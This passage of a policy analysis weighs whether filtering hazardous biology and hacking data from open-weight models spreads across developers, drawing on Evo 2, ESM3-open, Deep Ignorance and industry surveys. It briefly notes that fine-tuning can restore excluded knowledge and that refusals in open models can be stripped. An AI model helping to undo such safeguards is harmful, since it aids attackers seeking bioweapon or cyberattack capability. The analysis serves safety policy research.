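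Biology is the most promising subject for them, because an engineered disease could harm both countries whichever one it started in. Hacking is less promising, since both governments have agencies that do it.

Open weights remove one common obstacle to such agreements. Arms inspectors usually need permission to enter another country's facilities, but American and Chinese testers can download each other's models and examine them at home. Each government could therefore adopt its own filtering rules and check the other side's models without a treaty, although it would see a violation only after the weights were public.

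### Whether a norm would favour established companies

A filtering norm could become a barrier to newcomers. The computing is cheap, but a small company may not be able to afford biosecurity specialists, confidential testing and outside audits. Companies that sell closed models would also benefit if the rules weakened or delayed open ones. Chinese developers have a further reason to be suspicious of such a norm, because American officials considered restricting their models over a commercial dispute about distillation. MacCarthy proposes making access to the American market conditional on safety requirements, which would give the United States more leverage in talks with China but could strengthen that suspicion.

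A shared classifier and publicly funded tests would remove much of the cost of filtering for small developers. Filtering is less restrictive than a ban on open release, since people can still download, study and adapt the model. The risk to competition would be greater if the norm covered large parts of ordinary biology or all security knowledge, because users would have more reason to pay for an unfiltered closed model.

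Exempting small companies entirely would be a mistake, because one of them could become the holdout. It is better to base the duties on what a model can do, as Tse and colleagues broadly suggest, though models should be compared with the best open-weight models as well as with closed frontier models. A student's small language model would then need no special filter, while a start-up with a model as strong as Moonshot's would face the same requirements as Moonshot.

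## Whether one developer's filtering leads others to follow

A developer that filters before any industry norm exists may help create one if other developers copy it. This possibility matters most to a developer whose own filtering changes little because attackers can already download a substitute.

One developer's filtering could influence others most simply by showing that it does little damage to the model. Some developers may not filter because they expect such damage, and a rival could remove that fear by publishing a comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions. If such comparisons persuade developers, those who filter later would probably cite them when explaining their decisions.

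A first mover can also publish its classifier or filtered dataset. Its influence is then easiest to trace, since developers usually name the data and tools they reuse. It could also reach developers with no interest in safety, because anyone who trains only on the filtered dataset leaves out whatever the first mover removed.

Regulators may find it easier to require a practice once a company has shown that it works at scale. A rule whose drafters cited a particular developer's filter or copied its scope would be evidence of this.

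Finally, once some companies filter, customers and journalists can ask the others why they don't. Showing that reputation matters would require cases of developers that began filtering after they were criticized or lost business for not doing so. Companies rarely admit to acting out of embarrassment, so this is the hardest effect to establish.

### What the makers of biological models left out

The best precedent comes from models trained on DNA or protein sequences, whose developers began excluding viral data in 2024. Evo, a DNA model published that year, was trained on the genomes of bacteria, other simple organisms, and viruses that infect bacteria. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

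The team kept this exclusion for Evo 2, a much larger model that covers all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design or manipulate viruses that cause human disease. The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2's predictions did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, and testers who tried to make it produce such proteins got effectively random results.

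EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with ESM3-open, the protein model it released in 2024. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also trained an unfiltered version with the same compute. Filtering reduced the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins.

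Later studies of biological models found that further training on the excluded sequences can restore much of the lost ability with modest resources. Brixi and colleagues had warned that further training might get around their exclusion.

Both the Evo 2 team and EvolutionaryScale say they followed the same voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in biological design. These commitments could have led them to the same choice separately, so the similarity between Evo and ESM3-open doesn't show that one team copied the other.

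The influence of outside experts on Evo 2 is better documented. After the first Evo came out, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, called on governments to evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures where necessary. Brixi and colleagues cite that article and write that they worked with these experts to exclude the viruses. Three of the article's authors also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper. But the Evo team had already excluded these viruses once, so the experts reinforced an existing practice rather than persuading a new developer to adopt it.

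### How far the exclusion spread

Few other developers seem to have followed. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Excluding the leading general-purpose language models, only 1.4% have any documented safeguard, and 35% of those were trained on filtered data. These percentages are consistent with 17 models having safeguards and six of those being trained on filtered data, including Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

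Six out of nearly 1,200 makes the practice look rarer than it is, because many of these models design drug molecules or do other work that involves no viral sequences, so their developers had none to exclude.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *ViroBench*. They tested 66 models of DNA and RNA and sorted them by the viruses in their training data. Eight were trained on a wide range of viruses, 13 only on viruses that infect bacteria, and 38 on no viruses at all. The researchers classed the other seven separately, as RNA models.

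These numbers may overstate how many developers excluded data for safety reasons. A model trained only on the human genome, for example, lacks viral genomes whether or not its developer thought about safety, and eight of the 13 models limited to viruses of bacteria belong to the Evo family.

The other five are versions of Nucleotide Transformer v3, from a different developer. They are the most promising place to look for influence through shared data, because the Evo 2 team published its filtered training set, OpenGenome2, under an open licence. A developer that used this dataset without adding to it would have the same coverage. The match in coverage does not prove that this happened.

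Reuse can also spread unfiltered data. Epoch AI found that 253 models in its database are modified versions of earlier ones, and that 58 of these build on ESM-2, an older protein model whose training data included viral proteins. If a filtered model became the usual starting point instead, many small research groups would adopt its exclusions without having to decide on them.

Some developers knew about these exclusions but chose not to filter their own data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses and mentions the precautions taken for Evo and ESM3-open. The model's developers assessed the risk themselves, judged it to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans, and kept those viruses in. The earlier exclusions may still have encouraged them to assess the risk.

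### The order of events for language models

Developers were already filtering pretraining data before the experiments of August 2025. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, both released earlier, as examples. Companies also filter for other reasons, such as removing personal information, so a developer's general statement that it filters its data is weak evidence that it removes hazardous knowledge.

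The main events since then, along with an earlier Chinese recommendation, are:

| Date | Event | Connection to the 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China's TC260 asks developers to exclude sensitive weapons data | Came before them |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss after filtering some biology data | Came before them |
| August 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues publish *Deep Ignorance*, and Anthropic publishes its own experiment | These are the experiments |
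| After Inkling's release in July 2026 | Thinking Machines discusses filtering as a research direction | Cites both |
| October 2026 | Moonshot announces the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gives its own test results as the reason |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend filtering | Cites *Deep Ignorance* |

The clearest links between one group's filtering work and another's are citations. Thinking Machines says it builds on filtering work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind *Deep Ignorance*. But it justified releasing Inkling by comparing it with existing models, so the filtering experiments seem to have influenced what the company wants to study more than how it decided to release a model.

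Tse and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* and thank one of its authors, Stephen Casper, for feedback on their framework. This is good evidence that the 2025 work influenced their recommendation, but much weaker evidence about what Z.ai removes from its own training data.

Moonshot's case is less clear. The 2025 experiments concerned biology and weapons of mass destruction, while Moonshot filtered hacking material and may have had China's proposed export rules in mind. Moonshot may have known about the earlier research, but the order of events can't show that the company would have acted differently without that research.

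The order in which developers publish can wrongly suggest that one followed another. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment came out in the same month, and work on both must have begun well before, so neither is likely to have prompted the other. Both teams were responding to the same concern about biological weapons. If Anthropic had published six months later, readers could easily have assumed that it was following O'Brien and colleagues.

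Developers may also share advisers. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the nonprofit supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering, and that these fed directly into the design of several leading models. This is the best evidence that sharing tools affects what developers do. But the tools came from an outside organisation, so two companies that received the same list could end up with similar filters without either influencing the other.

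O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies keep the details of pretraining private to protect their competitive position and to reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits. If a developer announces only that it filtered a model's training data, competitors therefore can't learn from the announcement whether filtering is cheap or how to do it.

The results in *Deep Ignorance* are more useful because they show that filtering required little extra computing and had little effect on general performance, although the strictest filter slightly lowered the score on one test of general knowledge. They do not reassure a company whose customers need the model to know the removed subject.

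### Rules and reputation

Policy researchers already use the biological exclusions as evidence. The proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels cites the weaker performance of Evo 2 and ESM3-open on viruses to argue that controlling a small amount of data can limit a model's capabilities. *The time window before biological AI spreads* draws a similar lesson from Evo 2 and recommends that evaluators consider how much more capable a model might become with additional biological data.

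These arguments support data controls and better testing as much as they support mandatory filtering. Politicians have also shown some interest. At a British parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers needed to train models on everything. In China, however, TC260 recommended excluding weapons data before the best-known experiments took place, so its recommendation may have encouraged developers to filter, rather than their filtering prompting the recommendation.

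There is little evidence that reputation pressures developers to filter. Public comparisons could create such pressure, and SecureBio has published one that covers 52 models. The share of dangerous biology questions that models refused ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Developers get no credit for filtering when their models are compared on refusal scores. A filtered model might answer a dangerous question incorrectly and lose points, even though the answer was useless. An unfiltered model that refused the same question would score well, although anyone could remove the refusal. To reward filtering, a comparison would have to measure how accurately models answer such questions after testers have removed their refusals.

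Publishing that comparison would also help attackers choose a model. Epoch AI removed safeguard information from the public version of its biology database, and researchers with a legitimate interest must request it. Regulators and large customers could still use confidential results, but ordinary users could not hold a developer to account without seeing them.

### How an example can backfire

If reporters and regulators praise any company that announces a filter, a developer can earn undeserved credit by removing only a few obvious documents. Other developers may then announce similar filters without doing the harder work of testing what hazardous knowledge their models still contain.

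False assurance is more serious when it affects the decision to release a model. Suppose a developer would have a 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model without a filter, but a 90% chance if it believed a filter had made the model safe. If the filter only halves the expected harm from publication, the developer's misplaced confidence raises the overall expected harm from 30% to 45% of the harm expected from publishing the unfiltered model.

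These probabilities are invented, but the concern is realistic, since some developers of biological models have already cited filtering to justify publication. Epoch AI warns against treating the existence of a safeguard as evidence that a model can't cause harm. A developer can reduce this danger by assuming, when deciding whether to publish, that an attacker will restore at least part of the missing knowledge.

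Filtering can also create demand for unfiltered models. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, complain that safety exclusions in models such as Evo created a "safety-driven blind spot" for virologists. They trained their own model, LucaVirus, on 15.7 million viral sequences. Its intended uses include discovering unknown viruses and finding antibodies that might work against new ones.

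Pan and colleagues still took some care over biosecurity, which was part of why they chose a design suited to analysing sequences instead of generating them. They also wanted to fix technical weaknesses in existing models, so they might have built LucaVirus even if Evo's developers had excluded nothing. But they name the exclusions as part of the problem they set out to solve, which is stronger evidence of influence than dates alone.

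Demand for such models is likely to continue because virologists have good reasons to want them. When Ye and colleagues retrained a small model on genetic data from more varied organisms, it did 67.5% better than the original. Giving vetted researchers access to an unfiltered version could reduce the incentive to build public alternatives.

In the earlier example with five equally fast developers, one developer's filtering delays the first unfiltered release by about five weeks. If the gap then attracts one new developer working at the same speed, five are again building unfiltered models and the delay disappears.

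### How much an example is worth

In the same example, a second developer that filters adds two months of delay. If the first developer's filtering makes one other developer 20 percentage points more likely to filter, it adds roughly 12 days of delay on average, a third of what the first developer achieves by itself.

A wider effect would add much more delay, because the last few developers to join add the most. If the example created a 10% chance that three others would join, the average added delay would be nearly eight weeks, more than the direct effect. The calculation counts only developers that would not otherwise have filtered, and their number is the hardest to establish.

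The evidence so far does not justify assuming such a large effect. In biology, the filtering of Evo and ESM3-open gave policy researchers useful evidence, but few developers clearly followed their example, and at least one team built a model partly to fill the gap left by the filtering. Among language models, the 2025 experiments influenced later recommendations and research plans, but there is no well-documented case of a leading open-weight developer filtering hazardous knowledge because a competitor had.

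That record covers only about two years, and developers need time to change how they train models. Setting a precedent is therefore a reasonable extra reason to use a filter that is cheap and removes little of value. It is a poor reason to use an expensive filter that would otherwise achieve almost nothing, and it can't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous if the filter failed.

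The first developer to filter can make others more likely to follow by publishing its costs and test results, and by sharing its method where that is safe. SecureBio's experience suggests that companies will use such material when someone prepares it for them.
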